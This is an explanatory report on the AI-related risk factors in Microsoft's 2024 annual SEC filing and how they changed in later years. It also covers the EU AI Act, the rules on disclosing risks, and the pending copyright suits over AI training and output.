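# Microsoft's 2024 annual report: its risk factors on AI regulation, copyright and datacenters

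## What is this filing, and what must its risk section disclose?

A Form 10-K is the annual report that a company with publicly traded shares in the United States files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Its numbered items follow a fixed order. Item 1 describes the business, Item 1A describes the risks to it, and later items contain management's analysis and the audited financial statements. Anyone can read it on EDGAR, the SEC's database. A company that files a false or incomplete 10-K risks SEC enforcement, shareholder lawsuits and sometimes criminal charges against its executives, so lawyers review the filing far more closely than a chief executive's speech.

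Microsoft filed this 10-K on 30 July 2024. It covers fiscal year 2024 (FY2024), which ran from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2024. On the same day, Microsoft (2024) reported revenue of $245.1 billion for the year, up 16%, and net income of $88.1 billion, up 22%. Combined revenue from Azure, its service for renting out computing power over the internet, and its other cloud services grew 29% in the year's last quarter.

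AI appears throughout the description of the business. In Item 1, Microsoft called its office software subscription "an AI first platform" and listed versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, for Windows, web search, programming and security work. Much of this depended on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, whose models Microsoft used across its consumer and business products. OpenAI ran all of its computing on Azure, its exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft had increased its spending on supercomputers for OpenAI's research. The partnership comes up again in the risk section, under acquisitions and alliances, where Microsoft told investors that it has limited control over its partners and that an arrangement may end early or need renegotiation. Most of the section's other warnings use "may" or "could", but Microsoft wrote that the cost of building infrastructure for cloud and AI services "will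 reduce the operating margins".

### What Item 1A has to contain

The requirement to disclose risks began as advice in 1964, when the SEC suggested that sellers of "speculative" securities summarize the main risks in a few short paragraphs, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The SEC made this a rule for all public offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual reports in 2005. The rule is now Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements.

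Item 105 requires the company to discuss the material factors that make investing in it speculative or risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The section therefore covers harm to others only to the extent that it could hurt the company through fines, lawsuits, lost sales or a damaged reputation.

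The rule also requires each risk to have its own descriptive heading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company. The text in FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* requires plain English. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and those that do must put them at the end under a general caption. According to the National Law Review, when the SEC last amended the rule, it said it expected risk factors more tailored to each company's circumstances, fewer generic ones, and perhaps shorter sections. A company must add a summary if its discussion is longer than 15 pages, and Microsoft's is 14 pages long, from page 20 to page 33.

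Item 105 does not require companies to state how likely a harm is or how much it would cost, and Microsoft gave no probability or estimate of loss for any of its AI risks. One of the few sums in the section is the $28.9 billion that the US tax authority is seeking in an existing dispute over the years 2004 to 2013. Readers cannot tell from a warning's length or position in the section how seriously the company takes it.

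The contingencies note works differently because it is part of the financial statements, where accounting rules set thresholds. A company must record a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, and must describe the case if a material loss is at least reasonably possible. Microsoft referred to the first test on page 30, where it warned that a lawsuit could hurt its results in the period when a bad outcome becomes "probable and reasonably estimable". So a company can consistently warn about a type of lawsuit in Item 1A, because it might matter to an investor, and record nothing for it in the accounts, because a loss is not yet both probable and estimable.

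### Two legal pressures on the wording

The first pressure on companies is to list risks broadly. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements such as sales forecasts. Shareholders generally cannot win damages over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company labeled it as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A practitioner guide from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that risk factors serve as those warnings. On page 3 of its 10-K, Microsoft named the 1995 Act, listed the words that mark a forward-looking statement ("believe", "expect", "may" and others) and referred readers to "Risk Factors".

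Companies can't know in advance which of their forecasts will fail, and an extra warning takes little effort to write and may later defeat a lawsuit, so risk sections grow long. Paul Atkins, who was an SEC commissioner when the agency extended the rule to annual reports in 2005 and now chairs it, complained about this in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), he wanted companies freed from having to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation". Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes two remedies he suggested. The SEC could publish a common list of general hazards, separate from company filings, for companies to refer to, and it could create a new safe harbor for companies that leave out the effects of publicized events.

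The second pressure, from the courts, is to avoid describing past events as future risks. The safe harbor protects statements about the future, but it gives little protection to a company that warns that something "could" happen when it already has.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the clearest example. The facts below are its shareholders' allegations, which a court must accept as true when it decides whether a suit may go ahead. In the spring of 2018 Google's engineers found a bug in Google+, its social network. For three years the bug had let outside developers collect profile data that users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could only estimate that the bug had exposed hundreds of thousands of people. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest", and senior executives chose not to disclose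 the bug. Alphabet had already warned in its 10-K for 2017 that a security breach could damage its reputation and its business. On 23 April 2018, after the memo, it filed a quarterly report that referred to those warnings and said there had been "no material changes" to them. It repeated this in July. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story in October, and the shares fell on three successive days.

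A trial judge dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. Judge Ikuta (2021), writing for the court in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, held that a warning of risks that "could" or "may" occur is plausibly misleading to a reasonable investor when the company knows that they have materialized. Alphabet objected that its engineers had fixed the bug before it filed either report. The court rejected this argument because Alphabet's business depends on its users' trust, and fixing the bug did not undo three years of exposure.

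The ruling covered only the two quarterly reports, and the court upheld the dismissal of claims over ten other statements. Ikuta also distinguished an earlier case in which Tesla escaped liability because it had acknowledged in its warning that it had already met the kind of difficulty described. The Sixth Circuit had taken a different view in an unpublished decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that a warning about future harm generally gives investors no information about the present and so cannot mislead them about it. That reading has some merit, since everyone knows what a risk section is for, but Ikuta declined to follow it.

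Alphabet settled its case for $350 million before a verdict, and a judge approved the settlement on 30 September 2024, according to *Settlement of In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Robbins Geller. The journalist Jonathan Stempel reported that Google denied wrongdoing and found no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

The Ninth Circuit took the same approach to Facebook, now Meta. Facebook's 10-K for 2016 described improper access to users' data as something that might happen, although the shareholders said the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already obtained such data. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the shareholders had adequately pleaded that the risk statements were false. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2024 to hear Facebook's appeal, which was still pending when Microsoft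 filed its 10-K seven weeks later. The Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), dated 22 November, dismisses the appeal in a single sentence without deciding the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling standing. In February 2026 a trial judge let part of the suit proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors' Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026) reported, and in August the investors asked to sue as a class.

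Microsoft is headquartered in Washington State, inside the Ninth Circuit, and its lawyers plainly write with such cases in mind. On page 23 Microsoft described an attack by state-linked hackers on its email system in late 2023 and wrote that the incident "has and may continue to" harm its reputation. It referred to copyright claims over AI as "current". The section gives no probabilities, so this kind of wording is some of the best evidence a reader has of which risks have already materialized. "Has" is an admission, but "may" does not establish that nothing has happened yet.

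### How other companies disclose AI risks

The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, counting filings up to mid-August. A later count in PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) put the 2025 figure at 83%.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) is the best source on the wording of the warnings because it covers all filers and includes a close reading of a sample. The researchers searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, for the reporting years 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43%. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description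 of their business. Some of them may have good reason to fear other people's AI, but the figure is also consistent with lawyers adding a paragraph because other companies have one.

The close reading covered 444 sentences from 50 companies, including Microsoft and the rest of the ten largest US technology companies. Two researchers labeled each sentence by type of risk. The technology companies averaged 17 sentences on legal risks and 11 on competition, compared with 8 on harms to society such as misinformation or misuse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that broad boilerplate was common in every group. The technology companies also tended to attribute possible harms to third parties, such as customers who misuse a model, and seldom to their own part in building it. These are judgments from reading, and the researchers say they had no systematic measure of how common boilerplate was.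 Some of their findings also depend on how strictly one reads. For example, they report no disclosure about AI displacing workers, but Microsoft briefly named employment among the issues that could make an AI product controversial.

A generic warning might still be useful if it covered the harms that later occurred. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed such systems. Language models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the dataset included filings from both before and after the event.

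In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report, and in 44.5% it disclosed it both times. Disclosure closely followed materiality. Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society, such as damage to the news media or to elections.

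Even the 44.5% figure overstates how well the companies' filings warned of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident as covered if the filing mentioned the right type of harm, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A statement that AI may produce inaccurate content, for example, would cover any chatbot error, whenever it happened. Only about 1% of incidents led to a revision that mentioned the incident. An AI warning in a 10-K is therefore weak evidence of what a company expects. Specific details and changes in the text from one year to the next are stronger evidence.

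### Where the AI passages stand

Microsoft divided its FY2024 risk factors into seven categories, none about AI. The AI passages are in older categories, and some subjects come up twice. Copyright claims over AI appear on pages 26 and 31, and the European Union's AI Act appears on pages 26 and 30.

| Page | Group of risks | Subject of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Strategic and competitive | Customers and others misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services |
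| 26 | Cybersecurity, data privacy and platform abuse | Harm from AI that Microsoft or its partners build, and the liability that could follow |
| 27 | Operational | Land, energy and chips for datacenters; shortages of components |
| 30 | Legal, regulatory and litigation | New laws, including those on AI; claims and lawsuits in general |
| 31 | Intellectual property | Claims that Microsoft infringes the rights of others, including through AI |

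## What did it warn about harm from AI and AI regulation, and what was new?

Microsoft's main warning about AI harm is one long paragraph on page 26 of the FY2024 report, under a heading that begins "Issues in the development and use of AI". The paragraph begins with how a system is built and ends with how a failure might harm the company. It names no product or incident.

Microsoft first told investors that its AI is developed by its own teams or by others, "including our strategic partner, OpenAI". A flaw in a model that Microsoft did not train is therefore still a risk to Microsoft once the model is part of Copilot. The report then warned that algorithms or training methods may be flawed, and that datasets may be biased, insufficient or "overbroad". Microsoft did not explain "overbroad", but it probably means that a dataset may contain things a developer should have left out, such as private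 records. The risk factor also warned that an AI system's output may be offensive, illegal, inaccurate or otherwise harmful.

Microsoft warned that poor development or deployment of AI "by Microsoft or others" could lead to incidents that harm individuals, customers or society, stop products from working as intended, or put people off AI. A rival's accident could therefore cost Microsoft sales. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that large technology companies tend to attribute possible harms to third parties. Microsoft does some of that here, but it names itself first. It added that people may have to review some outputs, which could reduce the labor that customers buy Copilot to save.

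Microsoft warned that AI could expose it to legal liability, action by regulators, and damage to its reputation or competitive position. The legal risk could come from copyright claims, new AI laws, or new applications of older laws on privacy, data protection and consumer protection. An AI product could also hurt the company without breaking any law if it became controversial over human rights, privacy or employment.

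### Misuse and high-risk uses

Two shorter passages deal with what customers do. On page 22 Microsoft wrote that people may use its AI systems in "unintended or inappropriate" ways, and that some users may commit fraud or abuse through its cloud services. Its examples were unauthorized account access, payment fraud, cryptocurrency mining and cyberattacks. All of them are ordinary cloud abuses, and none needs AI. Microsoft said it was committed to detecting misuse but that its efforts might fail. (The sentence is missing its subject: "While are committed to detecting and controlling such misuse". Even a document that lawyers review this closely has typos.)

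The AI part of this passage was new. On page 25 of the FY2023 report, Microsoft described stolen credentials, unpaid bills and cryptocurrency mining without mentioning AI. But elsewhere in that report, it already warned that people might use AI to impersonate others, and that its services might "generate or disseminate" harmful or illegal content. In the FY2022 report, Microsoft had written only "disseminate".

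On page 26, just before the main AI warning, Microsoft wrote that customers run its products, including its AI products, in their own environments and "may deploy them in high-risk scenarios". As a result, it wrote, its products "may increasingly affect personal health and safety". Since at least 2018, Microsoft had used almost the same sentence about the Internet of Things, meaning networks of connected sensors and devices. In 2024 it widened the warning to cover everything it sells and added the reference to AI.

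The warning is reasonable because a model that is harmless when it drafts emails may be dangerous when it helps choose a drug dose, and Microsoft may not know which a customer is using it for. But Microsoft gave no example of a high-risk scenario and did not say whether its contracts forbid any such uses.

Microsoft also described AI as a security risk. In 2023 it warned that generative AI features might be vulnerable to unexpected attacks, and that using such models internally might give attackers new methods. In 2024 it added that attackers may use AI themselves.

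### What changed between 2023 and 2024

Most of the main AI warning in the FY2024 report came from the FY2023 report, Microsoft's first after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft rewrote more of the warning in FY2023 than in FY2024, adding references to OpenAI as a source of its AI, flawed training methods, overbroad data, harmful content, human review, and unintended use by customers and partners.

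Apart from copyright, the changes in 2024 were small. Microsoft added "inaccurate" to its list of what AI content may be. In 2023 it had warned of offensive and illegal content but not of errors, which were already a well-known weakness of chatbots. In 2024 it also added consumer protection to the older laws that might apply to AI, and it named the EU AI Act and the US AI Executive Order instead of referring to "new proposed legislation" in places such as the EU.

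Microsoft also added a risk that its AI products might be "contrary to our responsible AI policies and practices". The risk section does not define these policies, but the business description in the FY2023 report listed six principles for the company's AI work: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Publishing such principles helps to sell AI to cautious customers, but it also gives critics and regulators a standard to hold the company to. In the 2024 report, Microsoft acknowledges that it might fall short of its own standard and be harmed as a result, whether or not it breaks a law.

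### The warning from 2018 to 2026

The AI warning first appeared in Microsoft's report for FY2018, filed in August 2018. The company had never before discussed AI in such detail among its risks, according to CRN's *Microsoft Warns That Artificial Intelligence, Trade Policies May Present Risks To Business*. Microsoft already warned then of flawed algorithms, biased or insufficient data, and controversy over human rights, privacy and employment. But it had a different kind of system in mind. It worried that those flaws in algorithms and data could undermine the "decisions, predictions, or analysis" that AI applications produce, a phrase that fits loan-scoring software better than chatbots.

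By the FY2022 report, Microsoft (2022) had added regulatory action to the possible results and pointed to proposed EU legislation. It had also replaced a phrase about "inappropriate or controversial data practices" with a broader one about poor development or deployment, and it now said that incidents could harm individuals or society. In the 2018 version of the paragraph, Microsoft had mentioned harm only to itself and to the acceptance of AI. The warnings about social harm and European regulation were in place months before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI explains less of the warning than the timing suggests.

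The next year, Microsoft's *Risk Factors* for FY2025 added the word "deployment" to the heading. The body, on page 23 of Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025), extended the point about human review to inputs as well as outputs, and to "agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously". An agent can send a payment or delete a file before anyone reads its output, so human review at the end may come too late. Microsoft also wrote of "rising divergence globally" over how to handle AI's effects on society.

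Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) contains the most thorough revision of the paragraph since 2023, on pages 21 and 22. Microsoft warned that companion or highly personalized AI may lead users into harmful dependence, and that AI's effects may fall unevenly on vulnerable groups. A separate passage on page 21 says that emotionally engaging AI may pose distinct risks for children and adolescents. Microsoft also added product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, to the list of possible claims. It replaced OpenAI's name with "third parties" and removed a hopeful sentence about a future in which AI helps customers in their work and personal lives, which had been in the paragraph since 2018. It also cut the sentence about personal health and safety from the passage on high-risk uses, but kept the high-risk uses themselves. Microsoft gave no reasons for these cuts, so we can't assume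 that each one reflects a change of belief.

### The warning about AI laws

Microsoft gives a second, shorter warning about AI laws among its legal risks. This warning has become more specific over time, as the following extracts show.

| Report | Page | What Microsoft wrote about AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| FY2018 | 24 | Action on AI "could also emerge" |
| FY2022 | 32 | Action on AI "is emerging" |
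| FY2023 | 32 | An EU AI Act "is being considered" and may bring higher costs or fewer opportunities for its AI services |
| FY2024 | 30 | The Act "may increase costs" or affect its AI models and services in Europe |
| FY2025 | 24 | The same, with a list of areas that includes frontier model safety and content provenance |
| FY2026 | 24 | The same, with AI companions and digital replicas added to the list, and possible limits on cross-border access to advanced models |

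The warning changed less between 2023 and 2024 than it appears to, because Microsoft had already mentioned higher costs in 2023. In 2024 it removed the statement that the EU AI Act was still under consideration and extended the warning from AI services to "AI models and services". The added mention of models is consistent with the final law, which has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on.

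The EU had published the Act's final text on 12 July 2024, before Microsoft filed its report on 30 July, and the law entered into force on 1 August. Some compliance cost was almost certain, and only its size was in doubt. Microsoft used "will" for its infrastructure costs, so "may increase costs" looks like habit. It used the same words in the next two reports, when parts of the Act already applied.

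The Act's requirements for Microsoft depend on whether it is acting as a provider or a deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Microsoft is a provider of the models it develops and of products such as Copilot, including those that run on OpenAI's models. A bank that uses Microsoft's AI to screen job applicants is a deployer. Microsoft is also a deployer when its own staff use AI to screen applicants.

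Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Deployers' main duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs. The Act partly addresses Microsoft's concern about customers who use its products in dangerous settings by making those customers responsible for part of the risk.

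In 2025 the EU issued a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show how they comply with its AI rules. Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Signing does not protect a company that then breaks the rules.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% of FY2024 revenue is about $7.4 billion, or roughly one month's profit, though an actual fine could be far lower. Investors would want a figure like this, and Microsoft had given one for a similar law. In its FY2018 and FY2022 reports, it told them that fines under the EU's data protection law could reach 4% of worldwide revenue. In 2024 it gave no percentage for either law.

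The Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. So for an investor in 2024, the Act turned out to be a more immediate risk for Microsoft's models than for its customers' riskiest uses of them.

Microsoft also named the US AI Executive Order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, after the FY2023 report was filed. The order mostly instructed federal agencies, but it also led to a requirement that developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. It told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models, which would have affected Azure directly. President Trump revoked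 the order on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the FY2024 filing.

Microsoft dropped the order from its next report and discussed US policy on AI under trade instead. Page 25 of that report covered tariffs, export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models that the government had recently rescinded. Microsoft warned that a replacement could hurt its business. A year later, it added that governments may restrict the development or availability of advanced models, or access to them across borders, for safety, cybersecurity or national security reasons. The 2024 report's mention of the order was accurate, but it gave investors little idea of where American policy would go. The report's more general remark about inconsistent rules in different jurisdictions has held up better.

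### Has the harm occurred?

The AI paragraph in Microsoft's July 2024 report mentioned "regulatory action" only as something that "could" happen, but some was arguably already under way. Ten weeks earlier, in May, the European Commission had ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about generative AI in its search engine, Bing. The Commission was concerned about false answers, deepfakes and the manipulation of voters, and acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. An order for documents is not a finding that a company broke the law, and Microsoft's lawyers could fairly say that this one was too minor to list.

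In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of people in a federal court in Virginia over the kind of misuse the report had warned about. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safety controls and sold access to others, who made harmful images. The case involves both risks in the page 22 passage, account abuse and inappropriate use of AI. It also supports the warning that Microsoft's controls may fail, although Microsoft did detect the scheme. There is no sign that it noticeably affected the company's results.

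Through FY2025, Microsoft ended its AI paragraph by warning that harm might follow "if" it offered AI products that had unintended consequences or went against its policies. In the FY2026 report, it wrote "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience" such cases, including unintended consequences, unforeseen uses by customers and partners, and AI that operated in ways "inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices". By Microsoft's own account, the risk it had added in 2024 had materialized by mid-2026.

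Microsoft did not say which products were involved, how many cases there were or whether anyone was hurt. The change of wording also does not show when the problems began. AI products surely had unintended consequences before 2025, and the court rulings on hypothetical warnings give lawyers a reason to write "have" even when nothing dramatic has happened. Some of the shift toward candor is about software in general, since the warning about product quality changed in a similar way. In 2024 Microsoft wrote that its software "may" have reliability problems. In 2025 it changed the wording to "have and may", and in 2026 it applied the admission to "our AI and other software products".

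Microsoft's admissions are also inconsistent. In a shortened version of the misuse passage on page 16 of the same FY2026 report, Microsoft still wrote that customers or malicious actors "may" misuse its AI, more than a year after it had gone to court over such misuse.

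## What did it say about copyright, and which lawsuits lay behind the warning?

In its FY2023 report, Microsoft warned investors that others might accuse it of infringing their intellectual property, but the warning (p. 34) did not mention AI. In the FY2024 *Annual Report* (p. 31), Microsoft included "current copyright infringement and other claims arising from AI training and output" among the claims against it. It also changed its description of the deals it might have to sign to settle such claims, from "royalty and licensing agreements" to "royalty-bearing data access or licensing agreements". The old phrase suits a patent dispute, but the addition of "data access" suits a company that may have to pay for text it used to collect free from the web.

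"Training" and "output" refer to two different legal claims, and a company could win on the first and lose on the second. The training claim is that a developer infringed copyright by copying works to build a model, even if the model never repeats a sentence from them. The output claim is that the model's answers copy protected works.

Microsoft kept this wording in FY2025 but changed it to "AI training, inference, and output" in the FY2026 report (page 26). Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. Microsoft did not explain the addition, but it fits a newer part of the dispute, over chatbots that fetch web pages while answering and use what they find.

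The risk section names no publisher, author or case. Investors could tell from the word "current" that someone had made claims, but not who or for how much. Microsoft had also been slow to mention AI in this section. Programmers sued it over GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, in November 2022, eight months before the FY2023 report. Its lawyers could justify leaving that suit out because the programmers did not sue for copyright infringement, but that reason no longer applied by July 2024, when Microsoft was also facing copyright suits.

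### The suits pending in July 2024

| Suit | Start | Where it stands in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot programmers | November 2022 | An appeals court has upheld the dismissal of one claim; two contract claims remain |
| Authors' class actions | September 2023 to January 2024 | Both sides have filed their final briefs; no ruling on fair use |
| The New York Times | December 2023 | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |
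| The Intercept | February 2024 | A judge dismissed the claims against Microsoft in November 2024; the case against OpenAI continues |
| Daily News and seven other newspapers | April 2024 | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | June 2024 | Awaiting a ruling on fair use |

The GitHub programmers had published open-source code, which others may reuse on certain conditions, usually including credit to the author. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code almost word for word without that credit. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids removing copyright notices and similar information from a work. A trial judge dismissed this claim shortly before Microsoft filed its FY2024 report. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) upheld the dismissal for the Ninth Circuit on 16 September. He accepted that the programmers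 faced a substantial risk of injury and could therefore sue. But he reasoned that Copilot does not remove a notice, because it writes new code that never carried one. The court did not consider a second theory, about what goes into the model, because the programmers had forfeited it.

Miller's ruling is a narrow win for Microsoft. He did not decide whether copying code into a model, or out of it, infringes copyright, and his ruling does not bind the judge in New York, where the other suits are.

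Those suits are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. A judicial panel combined a dozen such cases in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023 and added Microsoft that December, and other writers brought similar class actions. Eight newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital filed the Daily News suit, and the Center for Investigative Reporting publishes the magazine *Mother Jones*.

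### The Times case

The *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI on 27 December 2023. It alleges that the companies copied millions of its articles to build the models behind ChatGPT and Copilot, and that these products repeat or closely summarize the articles, giving readers less reason to visit the newspaper or pay for it. It attached 100 examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reproducing long passages. The *Times* also sued over missing copyright notices, unfair competition and damage to its trademarks, and asked the court to order the destruction of models that contain its work.

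In its first response, in March 2024, Microsoft asked the court to dismiss some of the claims, including that it was liable for infringing text that users obtained from the products, but not the main claim about training. It compared language models to the video recorder, which the film industry had failed to stop in the 1980s even though some owners used it to infringe. Stein ruled on these motions in the spring of 2025. He dismissed the unfair competition claim and narrowed the claims over copyright notices, but let the main infringement claims go ahead. He found it plausible that the companies knew or had reason to know of users' infringement. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI's own page about the case lists two further orders narrowing the claims in 2026.

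The main defense is fair use, a rule of US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use (including whether it transforms the original), the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reported that on 4 September 2026 Microsoft asked Stein to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that training on books and news is fair use. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs asked for the opposite ruling the same day.

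Both companies say a model learns from works and does not reproduce them, which bears on the first fair use factor. The publishers say training is unlicensed copying to make a competing product, which bears on the first and fourth. The US government supports the companies and told Stein that training should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

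Retrieval, which means fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, is harder to defend than training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side, but its brief argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use and that retrieval probably isn't, as Rijo reported. An answer that repeats this morning's article can replace it, whereas a model's training may be far removed from any one article. The defendants also rely on an implied license, meaning permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a 76-page brief in which the news publishers deny that they gave any such permission.

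### Evidence about Microsoft itself

Some of the best evidence comes from the authors' case, in which Microsoft argued on 23 November that print sales of 125 of the books, all from before 2017, had fallen more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot appeared than before. This makes it harder to argue that the products replaced those books. But sales of older books often level off anyway, so AI could still have done harm, and the figures cannot show its effect on new books.

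The authors' expert found 437 word-for-word passages from 43 of 212 books, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). Microsoft's logs of Copilot use showed no such passages for 202 titles. Both findings can be true, because an expert who tries to extract a passage may succeed where ordinary users never try. The expert's result is better evidence that a model has stored the text, and the logs are better evidence of how much Copilot's output has hurt sales.

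Microsoft could also argue that OpenAI did most of the copying, an argument the plaintiffs have tried to rebut in advance. The book authors allege that Microsoft is directly liable because it passed copies of their books to OpenAI. They also allege vicarious liability, which generally requires that a defendant could have controlled the infringement and profited from it. Their brief asserts 194 works, according to PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports the publishers' allegations that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index behind Bing and ran a secret crawler for it. These are allegations in heavily redacted briefs, and no court has ruled on them. If they are true, the FY2024 report's remark that others, including OpenAI, may develop Microsoft's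 AI understates Microsoft's own part in it.

Stein had not ruled on fair use by early December 2026. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that briefing in the authors' case was complete and that the court would schedule a hearing. Earlier rulings elsewhere give him no clear guidance. In 2025 one California judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use. Another reached the same result for Meta, but mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. The judge in Meta's case suggested that a flood of AI-written books could count as such harm. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the plaintiffs in that case have since sought permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings.

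### Which of the predicted outcomes have happened?

Microsoft said infringement claims could lead it to pay for data or licenses, withdraw or redesign products, cover customers' losses, or face damages or court orders that stop sales.

Microsoft was already paying for data when it filed the report. In May 2024 Informa, the British owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to some of its content for an initial fee of more than $10 million, with further payments until 2027. Informa called it a "data access" agreement, the same phrase Microsoft used in its risk factor two months later. In November 2024 Bloomberg identified Microsoft as the buyer in a deal with the book publisher HarperCollins for selected nonfiction titles. The terms were $5,000 a title for three years, split between author and publisher, and authors could refuse. In February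 2026 Microsoft launched a marketplace where publishers, including the Associated Press and Condé Nast, can charge for the use of their content in AI products.

None of these sellers is a plaintiff in the suits above, so the deals are not settlements. Microsoft's willingness to pay for good data doesn't mean it thinks the law requires payment. The deals could still hurt Microsoft in court, because a publisher can cite them as evidence that it loses a sale when its work is copied without a license. The two California judges rejected that argument for training, reasoning that copyright owners have no right to a fee for a use that may be fair. But the argument may be stronger for current news in chatbot answers, where payments look more like ordinary licensing.

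No court has ordered Microsoft to withdraw or redesign an AI product in these cases, but it has made some changes by choice. In 2022, for example, GitHub added a filter to Copilot that can block suggestions matching public code. Destroying a model, as the *Times* wants, would be much more serious, because Microsoft would have to replace the model in every product that used it. The models of 2023 are now so old that the loss might still be small, unless an order also covered their successors.

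The warning about "indemnification commitments" with customers was already in the FY2023 report, and so predates Microsoft's best-known promise on AI. In September 2023 Microsoft told its business customers that if someone sued them for copyright infringement over their use of Copilot or its output, it would defend them and pay any judgment or settlement. The promise has conditions:

- The customer must use a covered commercial product, not a free consumer version.
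- It must keep the product's built-in guardrails and content filters on.
- It must not try to generate infringing material, and must have the right to use whatever it puts into the system.

In November 2023 Microsoft extended the promise to customers who build their own products on its Azure OpenAI Service, but they must also take specified precautions, such as testing their product for infringing output. These conditions make customers bear the cost of their own reckless use. They do much less to protect Microsoft if a court rules that ordinary output infringes, because many customers could then face claims at once. The suits in the table are against the developers, not their customers, so they have not tested the promise.

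The best guide to possible damages is Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, then the largest known copyright recovery in US history. The case was unusual because the judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then faced a class-action trial and a potentially ruinous award. The authors suing in New York also accuse OpenAI of using pirated books, so their case against Microsoft partly resembles the one against Anthropic. The newspapers' case differs because it mostly concerns articles that the companies collected from the open web.

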